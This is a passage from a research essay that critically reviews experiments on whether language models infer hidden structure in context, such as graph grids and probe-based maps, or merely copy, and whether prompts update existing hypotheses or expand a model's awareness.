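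The result shows that the model uses something in those directions, which counts against calling the map a mere by-product, but it doesn't show that the model uses the graph structure the map represents. The random control is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of what distinguishes one word from another. The map's directions contain much more of it, and they may also hold the record of the preceding word that an induction head searches for. A fairer control would delete three directions along which words differ just as much but which contain no information about the graph.

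Ransome's other finding supports Arditi's explanation. When the same words occupied new places on the grid, the map appeared in almost unrelated directions. We would expect this if each word's vector moves toward its neighbors' vectors, but not if the model keeps a general-purpose map and writes each new graph onto it. A general-purpose map should also help the model answer other questions about the graph, and Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction.

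### Walks from two graphs

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate inference from copying by mixing walks on a 4 × 4 grid and a 16-word ring in one prompt. Each stretch of 100 tokens came from one graph. They concluded that Llama-3.1-8B both infers structure and copies.

Part of their case comes from how fast the model learned. They fitted an S-shaped learning curve like that of Bigelow and colleagues, but let the starting log-odds of each graph depend on the length of its description:

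$$b=b_0-\lambda C$$

$C$ is the number of edges times 4 bits, which gives 96 bits for the grid and 64 for the ring. A positive $\lambda$ means the model needs more evidence to accept the more complex graph. The fitted $\lambda$ was positive, and the model learned the ring faster than the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that induction heads would treat all graphs alike, which would make $\lambda$ close to zero.

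That argument is unconvincing. The grid has 48 possible steps and the ring has 32, so a copier also needs a longer walk on the grid for each step to appear as often as on the ring. The model also learned the grid later as the ring's share of the prompt grew, but a copier would too, because fewer of the words then come from the grid. In one condition, the fitted $b_0$ ended at the lowest value the procedure allowed, so the estimate of $\lambda$ there is uncertain.

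When both graphs used the same 16 words and each supplied about half the text, principal component plots of the representations showed the grid in one pair of directions and the ring in another, at right angles to the first. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. The separation of the graphs is evidence against copying if mixing neighbors can't produce it, which could be tested by applying Arditi's averaging step to the same walks. The right angle is not further evidence, because principal components are always at right angles to one another.

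The paper's normalized Dirichlet energy doesn't support the impression its plots give. This measure divides the energy by the overall spread of the representations, and lower values mean a closer match to the graph. For the ring, it rose from 0.785 with a short context to 0.828 after 1,400 tokens, though the paper presents this as the geometry developing along with the behavior. The uncertainty on the second figure is 0.076, so there may have been no real change.

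### Patching and steering

Kowalyshyn and colleagues also used activation patching, which runs a model on two prompts and copies an activation from one run into the other. Their paired prompts ended with the same word, but one was a walk on the grid and the other a walk on the ring. To score a prediction, they took the average logit (a token's score before conversion to a probability) of the word's neighbors on one graph and subtracted the average for its neighbors on the other. An effect of 0 means that patching did not change this difference, and 1 means that the difference matched that of the run that supplied the activation.

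| Layer patched | Effect | Contrast for edges missing from the receiving prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete effect at layer 30 is unsurprising because the model has almost finished computing its prediction by then, so patching mostly copies that prediction into the other run.

The last column was meant to test whether the model only repeats steps it has seen. It covers neighbors whose edge never occurred in the prompt that received the patch. But the patched activation came from the other prompt, a 1,400-token walk in which those edges had probably occurred many times. An induction circuit could have recalled them there, and the patch would have carried the result over. Ruling out copying would require testing edges that are missing from both prompts.

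Steering is a better test of whether the model has a general signal for "grid" or "ring", because it adds the same vector to many different prompts. Kowalyshyn and colleagues used the difference between the average final activations of 1,000 grid prompts and 1,000 ring prompts. Adding five times this difference to the final activation in new ring prompts recovered 0.449 of the contrast between the graphs. A random vector of the same length recovered 0.019, and a vector computed with the grid and ring labels shuffled had almost no effect. Subtracting the vector moved the predictions by 0.192 in the opposite direction.

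The controls make it likely that the direction carries information about the type of graph. If this direction were all that separated the two kinds of prompt, adding the difference once would be the natural amount, but that recovered only 0.087. Edges missing from the prompt were also much harder to influence by steering. Most of what the model uses must therefore be more specific to the word and prompt, as a record of earlier steps would be.

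All these results come from one model, in a preprint. They make pure copying a somewhat less likely explanation, mainly because of the steering, but they don't show that the model infers a whole graph.

### Straighter paths through activation space

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured a different kind of reorganization. As a model reads a text, the activations of successive tokens at a given layer trace a path. If $v_k$ is the step from one token's activation to the next, the curvature at that point is the angle between successive steps:

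$$c_k=\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{\lVert v_{k+1}\rVert\,\lVert v_k\rVert}$$

Three activations in a straight line have a curvature of 0°, and a right-angled turn has a curvature of 90°. Straightening is the average curvature at the model's first layer minus that at a later layer. If the average curvature is 110° at the first layer and 95° at layer 20, the straightening is 15°. The idea is that a straighter path is easier to continue, so it should help the model predict the next token.

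Hosseini and colleagues found that Gemma-2-27B's representations of ordinary text became straighter up to the middle layers, and that shuffling the words reduced the effect. They also gave the model random walks on a 6 × 6 grid, with five-word test walks inserted early or late in the prompt. Late test walks were straighter in the middle layers, and the model distinguished valid next words from invalid ones much better on them. Across five prompt lengths, straightening correlated at 0.99 with the logits of valid neighbors. However, they did not intervene on the geometry to test whether straightening caused the higher logits, and two quantities that both rise steadily with prompt length would correlate strongly over five points even if neither caused the other.

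Hosseini and colleagues also looked for signs of copying, using a condition in which the exact test walk had already occurred once near the start of the prompt. This made almost no difference to the predictions, which they take as evidence that the model doesn't rely on copying alone. But a 6 × 6 grid has 120 possible steps, so a 1,024-token prompt already contains each step about eight or nine times, and one more occurrence would hardly affect a model that only copied.

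A second experiment is more informative because exact copying of word pairs can't explain its result. The walk moved over 16 hidden nodes. Each node stood for four words, such as four animals or four kinds of food, and the prompt showed one of the four at random. The researchers withheld certain pairs of words from neighboring nodes until the test. The model still favored these unseen pairs over invalid ones, though less strongly than pairs it had seen.

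The model may still have copied more loosely. The four words on a node were related in meaning, so a head that treats "dog" as roughly the same as "cat" could recall what had followed "cat". Giving each node four unrelated words would rule this out. If the model still succeeded, that would be good evidence that it had inferred the hidden nodes from the prompt.

### From walks to few-shot prompts

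In graph tracing, the model has to predict every word of the prompt. Few-shot prompts alternate between questions and answers, and Hosseini and colleagues found that Gemma's representations changed differently there. They divided each example into the question, the formatting that leads to the answer, and the answer. When the task was to name a country's capital, only the representations of the formatting became steadily straighter as examples accumulated. Those of the questions became less straight after the first example, and the straightness of the answers did not change. In a test with riddles, the representations of the answers became less straight when the prompt included examples.

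They conclude that a model has different strategies and that the prompt's structure determines which one it uses. The measurements show only that straightening doesn't accompany every kind of in-context learning. The measure also has very few angles to average when an answer is only one or two tokens long. Even so, findings about graph walks may not apply to the few-shot prompts that the latent-concept theory was meant to explain.

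Induction heads may also explain only part of in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that these heads form suddenly during training, just as in-context learning improves, and proposed that they drive a wide range of it. But an induction circuit can raise the probability only of tokens already in the prompt, so it can't continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish" when the examples contain only "German" and "Indian".

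Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this connection by making copying less useful during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model but ignored its loss on every token that an induction circuit could have predicted, which was 31.7 percent of all tokens. The model was much worse than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences. On 34 few-shot tasks that require generating an answer instead of copying one, it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it scored 22.1 percent and the ordinary model scored 15.1 percent.

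Models can therefore learn such tasks from examples without strong copying. A model that has induction heads may still use them for these tasks, and how much it relies on them depends partly on its design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary networks with networks that duplicate layers during training or apply the same layers repeatedly. Switching off the strongest induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the networks that reuse layers than in the ordinary networks.

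## Checking whether a model can use the structure it has represented

A researcher who knows the hidden grid can find it in a model's activations by averaging them and comparing distances. The grid affects the model's answers only if later layers read it from those activations and use it to make a prediction, which is not guaranteed.

A model may be unable to use a structure it has represented because each layer of a transformer can draw only on what earlier layers have computed. The grid in Park and colleagues' plots became clear at about layer 26 of 32, so only the last six layers could use it. If a question about the grid takes more processing than that, the grid forms too late to help. The grid may also be a by-product of copying, in which case no later layer needs to use it as a grid.

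In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026), Lepori, Linzen and colleagues introduced the term "deployable" for a representation that plays a causal role in the model's response to a given context. A representation that plays no such role is inert, even if a researcher can decode it. A representation is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts unlike the one that produced it. When Ransome deleted the map's directions, the model predicted next words less accurately, which suggests that the map is deployable for the walk. Lepori and colleagues asked whether models can use it for anything else.

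### The same walk in two places

The experiments used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion. The hidden graphs were square grids and lines, each with 16 or 25 words. The experiments measured Dirichlet energy and whether words more steps apart on the graph had representations that were farther apart.

Each walk appeared either in the user's message, with an instruction to reply with the next word, or as the start of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model only had to continue. Across 1,000 assignments of words to places, the models reliably gave a valid next word when continuing their own reply but struggled when the walk was in the user's message. Their representations were no worse when the walk was in the user's message, so poor encoding can't explain the difference.

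Lepori and colleagues set the length of each prompt to the point where the model's representations best matched the graph. For walks in the model's own reply, the length ranged from 100 words for OLMo 2 on the 4 × 4 grid to 1,550 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma on the 5 × 5 grid. Some of these walks were too short to show the whole graph. The smallest Gemma's best match on the 5 × 5 grid came after 100 words, when a walk has taken each of the 80 possible steps only slightly more than once on average. But the models still struggled when the walk in the user's message was 1,500 words long.

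A copying circuit could produce the same gap. Formatting markers separate the end of a user's message from the reply, so an induction head would search the context for a marker instead of the last word of the walk. The result therefore counts somewhat against the idea that the model predicts from a general map of the graph, but it doesn't rule out a map that contributes only while the walk continues.

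### Finding the word two steps down

The second experiment introduced a task called adaptive world modeling. The model reads a walk, then a few examples of a rule that links positions on the graph, and then has to apply the rule to a new word. Suppose the hidden grid is this one, which the model never sees laid out:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | lamp | river | coin |
| sand | bird | math | plane |
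| glove | tent | drum | leaf |
| salt | rope | clock | egg |

After the walk, the prompt pairs "apple" with "glove", "river" with "drum", "coin" with "leaf", "sand" with "salt", "bird" with "rope" and "math" with "clock". It then gives "lamp". The rule is "two steps down", so the answer is "tent". The walk never goes directly from "lamp" to "tent", so recalling what followed "lamp" isn't enough.

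Lepori and colleagues also used a "one step down" rule, for which the model can give some correct answers without applying the rule. A model that picks at random among the words next to the given word in the walk will be right 53.3 percent of the time on the 16-word line, 52.1 percent on the 25-word line, 33.3 percent on the 4 × 4 grid and 31.2 percent on the 5 × 5 grid.

The open-weight models did badly on nearly every combination of graph and rule. Their best results on grids were about 40 percent, on the 4 × 4 grid with the one-step and two-step rules. For the one-step rule, that is only slightly better than picking a neighbor at random. The two-step result is no more impressive, because a model that only avoided words it had already seen in the examples or the question would be right a third of the time. The six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves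 "tent", "plane" and "egg".

Several checks narrowed down the cause. When the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75 percent on the 4 × 4 grid with both rules, so they could learn the rules from examples. Longer walks didn't help, and a prompt containing three walks over the same arrangement of words, each followed by three examples of the rule, didn't help either.

Lepori and colleagues also compared the Dirichlet energy of the same words in the walk and in the examples, and found that the words followed the grid less closely in the examples. They take this as evidence that the model doesn't use the structure it has learned. More specifically, it suggests that the map doesn't carry over from the walk to later occurrences of the same words. One would expect this if the map comes from mixing each word with the word before it, because in the examples the preceding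 word is no longer a neighbor on the grid.

### Models that reason before answering

Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four closed models from 2025 that write out intermediate steps before they answer: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Some did much better than the open-weight models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

When the prompt described the grid explicitly, both Gemini models scored close to 100 percent. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. This test was lenient because the models didn't have to put any word in the right place. Telling the closed models the size of the grid, and that the examples linked positions on it, improved their answers but didn't make them perfect.

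The benefit of reasoning was also inconsistent. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning usually made it less accurate, but turning off reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes made it much more accurate. A correct answer from a reasoning model is also weak evidence about its internal map, because the model could work out the grid in writing and then read the answer from its own text, as it would from a grid supplied by the user.

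### Demonstrations from other arrangements

In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues replied with *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*. One of them, Core Francisco Park, was the first author of the original graph-tracing study. The team put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the question. Each had its own walk, examples of the two-step rule, a correct answer and a different assignment of words to places. The demonstrations therefore showed how to do the task but not which word went with which place in the final question.

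The tests covered nine models from seven families on five graph shapes, with 300 questions for each combination of model and shape. For the three Qwen3 models in the main experiments, accuracy on every shape rose with the number of demonstrations. It rose even when the demonstrations used different shapes from the question. Demonstrations without walks, without examples, or with random answers helped much less.

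The improvement didn't come from a clearer representation of the grid. Matsutani and colleagues trained a probe, a simple function that reads a chosen property from activations, to tell which words were neighbors. They scored it by how often it ranked a neighboring pair above a non-neighboring pair, so guessing would score 0.5. At layer 20 of Qwen3-4B on the 4 × 4 grid, the probe scored 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16.

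The map did move to different directions in the activation space. The directions that the probe used at the last layer overlapped by 0.19 between prompts with no demonstrations and prompts with 16, but by 0.88 between prompts with 16 and prompts with 32, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical directions). With demonstrations, the words in the rule's examples also followed the graph more closely. This is the best evidence that demonstrations help a model carry the map over from the walk. Mixing each word with the one before it doesn't easily explain the change, because the examples in the question were the same with and without demonstrations.

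### Erasing the map

To test whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the activations of the words in the question's walk. They then trained a new probe and repeated the removal, up to 20 times. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions and scaled the change to each word's activations to match the change from removing the probe's directions. Ransome's control lacked this scaling. The figures below show how much each removal lowered the log probability of the right answer on the 4 × 4 grid. A drop of 0.1 means the probability fell by about 10 percent.

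| Model | Map erased, no demonstrations | Control, no demonstrations | Map erased, 16 demonstrations | Control, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues subtracted the control's effect from the effect of erasing the map and checked whether the difference grew with demonstrations. It grew for all three of these models on all five graphs, and the increase was statistically significant in 12 of the 15 cases. They conclude that demonstrations make the models rely more on the map, though still only partly.

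The evidence is weaker than those counts suggest, because most of the change came from the control, random erasure. Adding demonstrations reduced the harm from random erasure in all 15 cases, but it increased the harm from erasing the map in eight and reduced it in seven. The comparison is informative only if random erasure measures how sensitive the model is to any disturbance of that size. Still, erasing the map did more harm than random erasure in nine cases with demonstrations and in only one without.

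Small effects are also hard to interpret because the erasure was incomplete. After 20 rounds, a new probe at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B still scored 0.68 with 16 demonstrations. As in Ransome's test, the erased directions may also have encoded which word followed which.

### Elimination and newer models

Demonstrations can also teach a model to eliminate words already used in the examples. Matsutani and colleagues tested how much this mattered by shuffling the words of the question's walk, which destroys the information about neighbors but leaves elimination possible. The Qwen3 models remained nearly as accurate, so much of their improvement must have come from elimination. But when models chose one of the three remaining words, they picked the right one more often than the third of the time expected by chance, so elimination can't account for all of the improvement.

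Newer closed models gave clearer results. With 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 percent accuracy, and shuffling the walk clearly reduced accuracy for it, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. These models had to answer in a single word with little or no reasoning, so the results don't show whether reasoning models released since GPT-5 can solve the task without demonstrations.

Shuffling shows that these models use information about neighbors, but it doesn't show that they use a map. In the example grid, a model could look up which words had followed "lamp", then which words had followed those. This gives "sand", "coin", "math", "tent" and "lamp" itself. The examples or the question already use all of these except "tent", so a model could find the answer from local transitions and elimination alone. A stricter test would make every word a possible answer and ask several kinds of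 question about the same walk, such as how far apart two words are.

The reply is therefore consistent with Lepori and colleagues' main observation, since models still do badly without demonstrations. But it weakens their broader claim that these representations are largely inert, because changing only the prompt seems to make some models use them more. The reply also used shorter walks, of 48 to 80 words, so its tests without demonstrations don't exactly repeat the earlier experiment.

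### What success or failure says about concepts

Failure on the two-step rule removes a reason for crediting the model with a new concept, because a person who had learned the layout of the grid could answer questions about it that the walk didn't cover. The failure doesn't prove that the model has learned only local statistics, since it may have a map that its later layers can't read in time or that it doesn't connect with the examples.

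Models can use internal structure more readily when the concepts are familiar. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, had models name the thing that a phrase describes, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". The accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B rose from 75 percent with one example to 88 percent with 24. Xu and colleagues found a set of directions in the middle and late layers that held the relations among the concepts, and concluded from interventions that the predictions depend on these directions. But the model had already learned about the moon in pretraining, so the prompt only had to bring out that concept.

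Success on the grid task would be better evidence of new structure. But pretraining covers grids, positions and moving down, and the prior could already include every arrangement of the words.

The effect of demonstrations doesn't require a new hypothesis either. Demonstrations from other graph shapes help, so they can't be supplying the layout the question requires. They may instead be evidence about how to read the prompt, making it more probable that the examples refer to positions in the walk. A Bayesian who had always considered that reading possible would change her answer for the same reason, without adding a hypothesis.

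## Deciding between updating and growing awareness

When extra demonstrations lead a model to use a grid it had ignored, the model may have gained a new hypothesis or begun to use one it already had. One argument, if sound, would settle the question without an experiment by showing that a model with fixed weights can never gain a hypothesis.

### The argument from fixed weights

A language model's next-token probabilities multiply to give the probability of a whole string:

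$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The weights therefore define one joint distribution over all strings up to the maximum length. Every next-token prediction is a conditional probability under that distribution, because dividing a string's probability by the probability of the same string without its last token gives the prediction for that token.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and GPT-3's context of 2,048 tokens allow about $10^{9600}$ full-length strings. A transformer's last step gives every token a positive probability, so each of these strings has a positive probability too. A prompt therefore can't introduce a new string or give probability to one that had none. A language model would then be a perfect example of a closed space, in which training fixes the distribution and a prompt only selects part of it.

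The premises hold for almost any predictor. The same product defines a joint distribution for a network with random weights or a table of invented numbers, as long as the probabilities after each text add up to 1. A predictor can satisfy the premises and still fail every coherence test for exchangeable data.

The argument also applies to a predictor whose list of hypotheses grows. Suppose a program starts with two coins, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7. After ten tosses it adds a third coin, whose rate is the share of heads so far, and gives it a probability of 0.2. If all ten tosses landed heads, the new coin always lands heads, and the forecast for the next toss is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The program has constructed a hypothesis that had no weight in its earlier forecasts. Its forecasts still define a joint distribution, which gives ten heads a probability of 0.01413 and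 eleven heads 0.01074. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.76, so the forecast looks like ordinary conditioning to anyone who sees only the sequences.

The growth in awareness does make the forecasts depend on the order of the tosses. Ten heads followed by a tail have a probability of 0.0034, but a tail followed by ten heads has a probability of 0.0045. Any prior over coins would give both sequences the same probability, so none could produce these forecasts. However, order effects have many other causes.

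The same argument would imply that people never think of anything new. Someone who knew everything about the woman with the coins could in principle write down how probable each of her next words was after every possible conversation, and those probabilities would also form one joint distribution. The argument misses a distinction drawn in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012). In the paper's games, a player's strategy specifies what she would do in every situation that could arise, including situations she hasn't conceived of. The modeler can write down the whole strategy, but the player doesn't "own" it at the start. A language model's weights are a strategy in this sense. They fix its response to every prompt, but this doesn't mean that the model was already taking into account every possibility a prompt might raise.

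The joint distribution is also over strings, while the Bayesian account is about tasks, concepts or states of the world. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70 percent and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance of no rain at 40 percent. Its string probabilities are coherent, since each answer is a likely continuation of its question, but the answers contradict each other as beliefs about the weather because they add up to 110 percent. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the probabilities models state violate basic identities of this kind. It also found that when a model judged the same question repeatedly, its answers varied most if their average was near the middle of the scale.

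A prompt can't give a model a way of responding that its weights didn't already determine. Whether the model responds by updating old hypotheses or building new ones is a question about tasks, and we can't answer it from the distribution over strings.

### Three readings of one prediction

Updating presupposes that there is already something to update. Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, illustrates this with a case from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Someone looks at a cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule works out what this implies for her other beliefs, but it doesn't explain how she came to be able to think of the three colours. Wu also reports a distinction that Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum drew for their own models in 2007, between the hypotheses a model could consider and those it is considering now. With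 that distinction, there are three ways to read a good prediction on an unfamiliar task:

- **Wide prior:** the task had positive probability all along and contributed to every prediction, and the prompt raised its weight.
- **Neglected possibility:** the model could represent the task but left it out of its predictions until the prompt brought it in.
- **Real expansion:** nothing in the model stood for the task beforehand, and the prompt led the model to construct it.

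The wide prior explains most of the results. Networks trained on enough regression tasks match ridge regression on new ones from the first few examples, and they don't need a signal in the prompt that the task is new. A learner that already gave every weight vector some probability should behave this way. Rapid learning of labels such as "foo" and "bar" is also consistent with a wide prior.

This reading is hard to defend when no single prior fits a model's behaviour. Aswadi and colleagues recovered the prior of a regression network trained on eight tasks, but updating that prior on examples from a new task didn't give the posterior they recovered. The reading is also hard to reconcile with predictions that change when the same coin tosses arrive in a different order, unless the model learned a prior in which order matters. Testing the reading requires estimating the prior first.

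The neglected possibility closely parallels Mahtani's argument that people can have attitudes toward possibilities they aren't considering. She takes her cases from the philosopher Richard Bradley. A visitor who has never been to a town doesn't know that a bus goes there, another person has heard of something but can't recall it, and a third has deliberately set a possibility aside. Bradley holds that none of them can have an attitude toward the missing possibility. Mahtani replies that the visitor would accept or refuse a bet on the bus if offered one, and might or might not stop to read a timetable. She leaves open whether this attitude is a probability the visitor had all along or something else. If it is a probability, the visitor was never unaware, and the neglected-possibility reading differs from the wide prior only in which hypotheses the model was using at the time.

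Among the results on language models, the grid experiments fit this reading best. A probe could find the neighbours in the activations before any demonstrations appeared, so the demonstrations may have led the model to use a layout it already had. Simple regression networks are the opposite case, because they seem to use their whole range of tasks without any cue.

Neglect also allows beliefs to change without new evidence, which ordinary conditioning doesn't. Mahtani describes a philosopher who considers three propositions for some time, then sees how they are related and changes her mind about one of them. Mahtani regards such changes as a general problem for Bayesians. Similarly, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can change its answer, even though the new text it conditions on contains no new information about the world.

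Real expansion is the least supported reading. Regression networks handled tasks from new regions only after varied training, the urn network treated an unfamiliar urn as one of the eight from its training, and Yadlowsky and colleagues' network gave erratic predictions for sums of lines and sine waves. A learner that builds new hypotheses when the old ones fail should have done better in all three cases.

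These failures don't show that expansion is impossible, since the program with the third coin expands its list by a fixed rule. A language model might do something similar by combining operations it already has. Wu considers programs that learn number concepts by composing elements of a fixed language, and accepts that this can explain how a learner gains usable new resources, though not where the elements came from. If a language model gave the combination some probability before the prompt, the prompt updated a wide prior. If the model put the parts together only when it needed them, as the coin program does, "expansion" seems the better word, although de Canson would class even this as a refinement of what the learner could already discern.

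### Mentioning a third possibility

A direct test is to raise a possibility without giving any evidence for it, and to see how the model's other probabilities respond. Take the mechanic's problem of a car that won't start:

1. In a new conversation, ask the model how probable it is that the cause is a flat battery, a failed starter motor or something else.
2. In another new conversation, mention that broken cables can also stop a car from starting, and ask again with the cable on the list.
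3. Compare the ratio of battery to starter in the two answers, and also their total.

The numbers below, in percent, are invented to show the main outcomes.

| | Battery | Starter | Cable | Something else | Battery ÷ starter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mention | 54 | 36 | not listed | 10 | 1.5 |
| After: "something else" divides | 54 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| After: old causes shrink in proportion | 48 | 32 | 16 | 4 | 1.5 |
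| After: old causes shrink unevenly | 40 | 40 | 16 | 4 | 1.0 |

A model with a wide prior had already counted the cable under "something else". If mentioning the cable carries no information, the model should only divide the 10 percent it gave to "something else" and leave the probabilities of the battery and the starter unchanged. If the model had neglected the cable or never represented it, the old causes have to lose some probability to it. Reverse Bayesianism, the rule that old probabilities keep their ratios when a possibility is added, then requires the old probabilities to shrink by the same proportion.

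The ratio should therefore stay constant on any of the three readings, so it can't distinguish between them. The total for the two causes is more informative, since it stays at 90 percent for the wide prior and falls to 80 percent in the second outcome. But this test works only if the first question offers "something else" as an answer. If the two causes had to add up to 100 percent, a model with a wide prior would answer 60 and 40, then 54 and 36 once the list was longer, and an observer would mistake the effect of the question's format for growing awareness.

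A changed ratio is also hard to interpret. It violates reverse Bayesianism, but that rule may be wrong. The philosopher Pettigrew examined whether the arguments for how people should respond to evidence extend to growing awareness, and found that they constrain the response to growing awareness much less. Roussos's point about classification is relevant here too. If the new possibility were a corroded battery terminal, a model might count it as a battery fault, and the battery's share should then stay the same or rise. A good test therefore needs a third possibility that clearly excludes the other two.

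Researchers can avoid relying on stated probabilities by using draws, as in Schipper's setting. In the bird example, a researcher could read the probabilities of another finch and another heron from the model's next-token predictions and check that their ratio stays the same after the owl appears. But a model that gradually discounts old observations would pass this test too, because an owl reduces the weight of the finches and the heron by the same factor.

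### Why a mention is never neutral

People seldom mention broken cables for no reason, and a model trained on their writing will have learned this. Suppose someone who describes a car that won't start mentions cables 5 percent of the time when the battery is flat, 10 percent when the starter has failed, 30 percent when a cable is broken, and 5 percent otherwise. A Bayesian who began with probabilities of 54 percent for the battery, 36 for the starter, 6 for a cable and 4 for anything else would update to about 33, 43, 22 and 2 percent. The ratio of battery to starter falls from 1.5 to 0.75, even though this reasoner had considered every possibility from the start.

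Halpern and Piermont go further and allow the discovery of a possibility to be informative in itself. Their example is a mathematician who first hears of the Riemann hypothesis. He learns only that it exists, but he may change his methods of proof and his opinion of what is true. For a language model, the prompt could say that the extra cause was drawn at random. Its mention should then give far less evidence about this particular car, but it would still show that the first list was incomplete.

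The wording that introduces new information can also affect how far a model updates. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured how far one new sentence moved a model's probability for a hypothesis, using a dataset of 240 everyday situations, each with one sentence that strengthens the hypothesis and one that weakens it. In all 15 set-ups tested, which included recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, it moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence was introduced with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned".

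The answer format alone can distort the ratio. Models asked for a single probability often output 0 or 100 percent, and the ratio is undefined if the starter gets 0. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates and averaged them, these answers became less common in all 15 set-ups, but in most set-ups the average also moved less in response to the new sentence. Earlier studies that Jhang cites found that models mostly output confidence levels in multiples of five. Rounding 48 and 32 percent to 50 and 30 would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 1.67 without any change in belief.

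Listing the cable separately can also raise its share. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) reports that the psychologists Tversky and Koehler thought spelling out the parts of an event makes people judge the event more probable by drawing attention to those parts. If they were right, this is a human example of neglecting a possibility. The paper instead attributes the effect to random noise in otherwise correct judgments.

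Noise alone can produce the same fall in the total. Suppose a judge estimates probabilities by recalling instances, and misreads 5 percent of them as their opposite. A cause with a true share of 10 percent then gets an average estimate of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14 percent. If the judge instead splits that share into the cable (6 percent) and everything else (4 percent) and estimates each separately, the estimates are 10.4 and 8.6 percent, which add up to 19. Once the judge rescales all the answers to add up to 100, the battery and the starter together fall from 87 to 83 percent, even though the judge's underlying beliefs haven't changed.

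Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant text can lower a model's confidence on science questions. Repeated questions can also cause drift, and a model can fail the martingale test for reasons unrelated to new hypotheses.

Simple controls would address most of this. Researchers could ask the original question twice in separate conversations to measure ordinary variation, insert an irrelevant sentence of the same length, and try several wordings. The most useful control would vary which third cause the prompt mentions. The model would first list every cause it can think of, and the prompt would then mention either a cause from that list or one the model left out. If the battery and starter lose the same amount of probability in both cases, the loss comes from the longer list of answers. If they lose more when the model had left the cause out, that would be evidence of neglect or growth.

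### Telling neglect from absence

If the old causes do lose more probability to possibilities that the model hadn't listed, the model might have neglected those possibilities or had no representation of them. Mahtani's example of the flat, in which two visitors would differ in their surprise at meeting another tenant, suggests one way to find out which. One can measure a language model's surprise without asking it a question, by taking the probability it gives to the words "a broken cable" at the end of a story about a car that won't start.

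If the model treats a broken cable as fairly probable in the story but omits it from its list of causes, the model could represent the cable and neglected it when making the list. A tiny probability would be less informative, because every string has some probability. The probability also depends on how people write, and stories may mention unusual causes more often than mechanics find them.

Another sign is how a learner reacts to a report it can't explain. Heifetz and colleagues describe a decision maker advised by an expert who has the same interests and faces a heavy penalty for lying. The expert can report state 0 or state 1, each of which calls for a different policy, and she reports state 1.

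- If she had thought of state 1 and given it probability zero, she infers that she was wrong and adopts the policy for state 1.
- If she had never conceived of state 1, she concludes that the expert has acted irrationally and keeps the policy for state 0.

Someone who assigns a hypothesis probability zero therefore acts differently after the same report from someone who is unaware of the hypothesis. This difference depends on the decision maker looking for the best explanation of the expert's conduct, because Bayes' rule alone would leave the probability at zero. Heifetz and colleagues add that the surprise could also make an unaware person think of a different state that explains the report, possibly the wrong one. A language model that dismisses a reliable but puzzling report would be acting like the unaware person, although poor reasoning could produce the same behavior.

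A limited search of preprints found no published experiment testing whether mentioning a third possibility to a language model changes the ratio of the probabilities it assigns to the first two. The search did not cover decoy effects, in which a third option changes the choice between two others, so similar work may exist there.

The closest experiments don't fully separate updating from growing awareness. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to estimate which of two people at a hospital, a man and a woman, was the doctor and which the nurse. It then told them that one of the two had performed surgery, and compared their new estimates with what Bayes' rule implied from their earlier answers. The two alternatives stayed fixed throughout, and their probabilities had to add up to 100. Jhang's opening example introduces a rival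 explanation. Wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but then a new sentence says that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby. That sentence is evidence as well as a new idea, and the method tracks only one hypothesis at a time.

### Choosing a policy in advance

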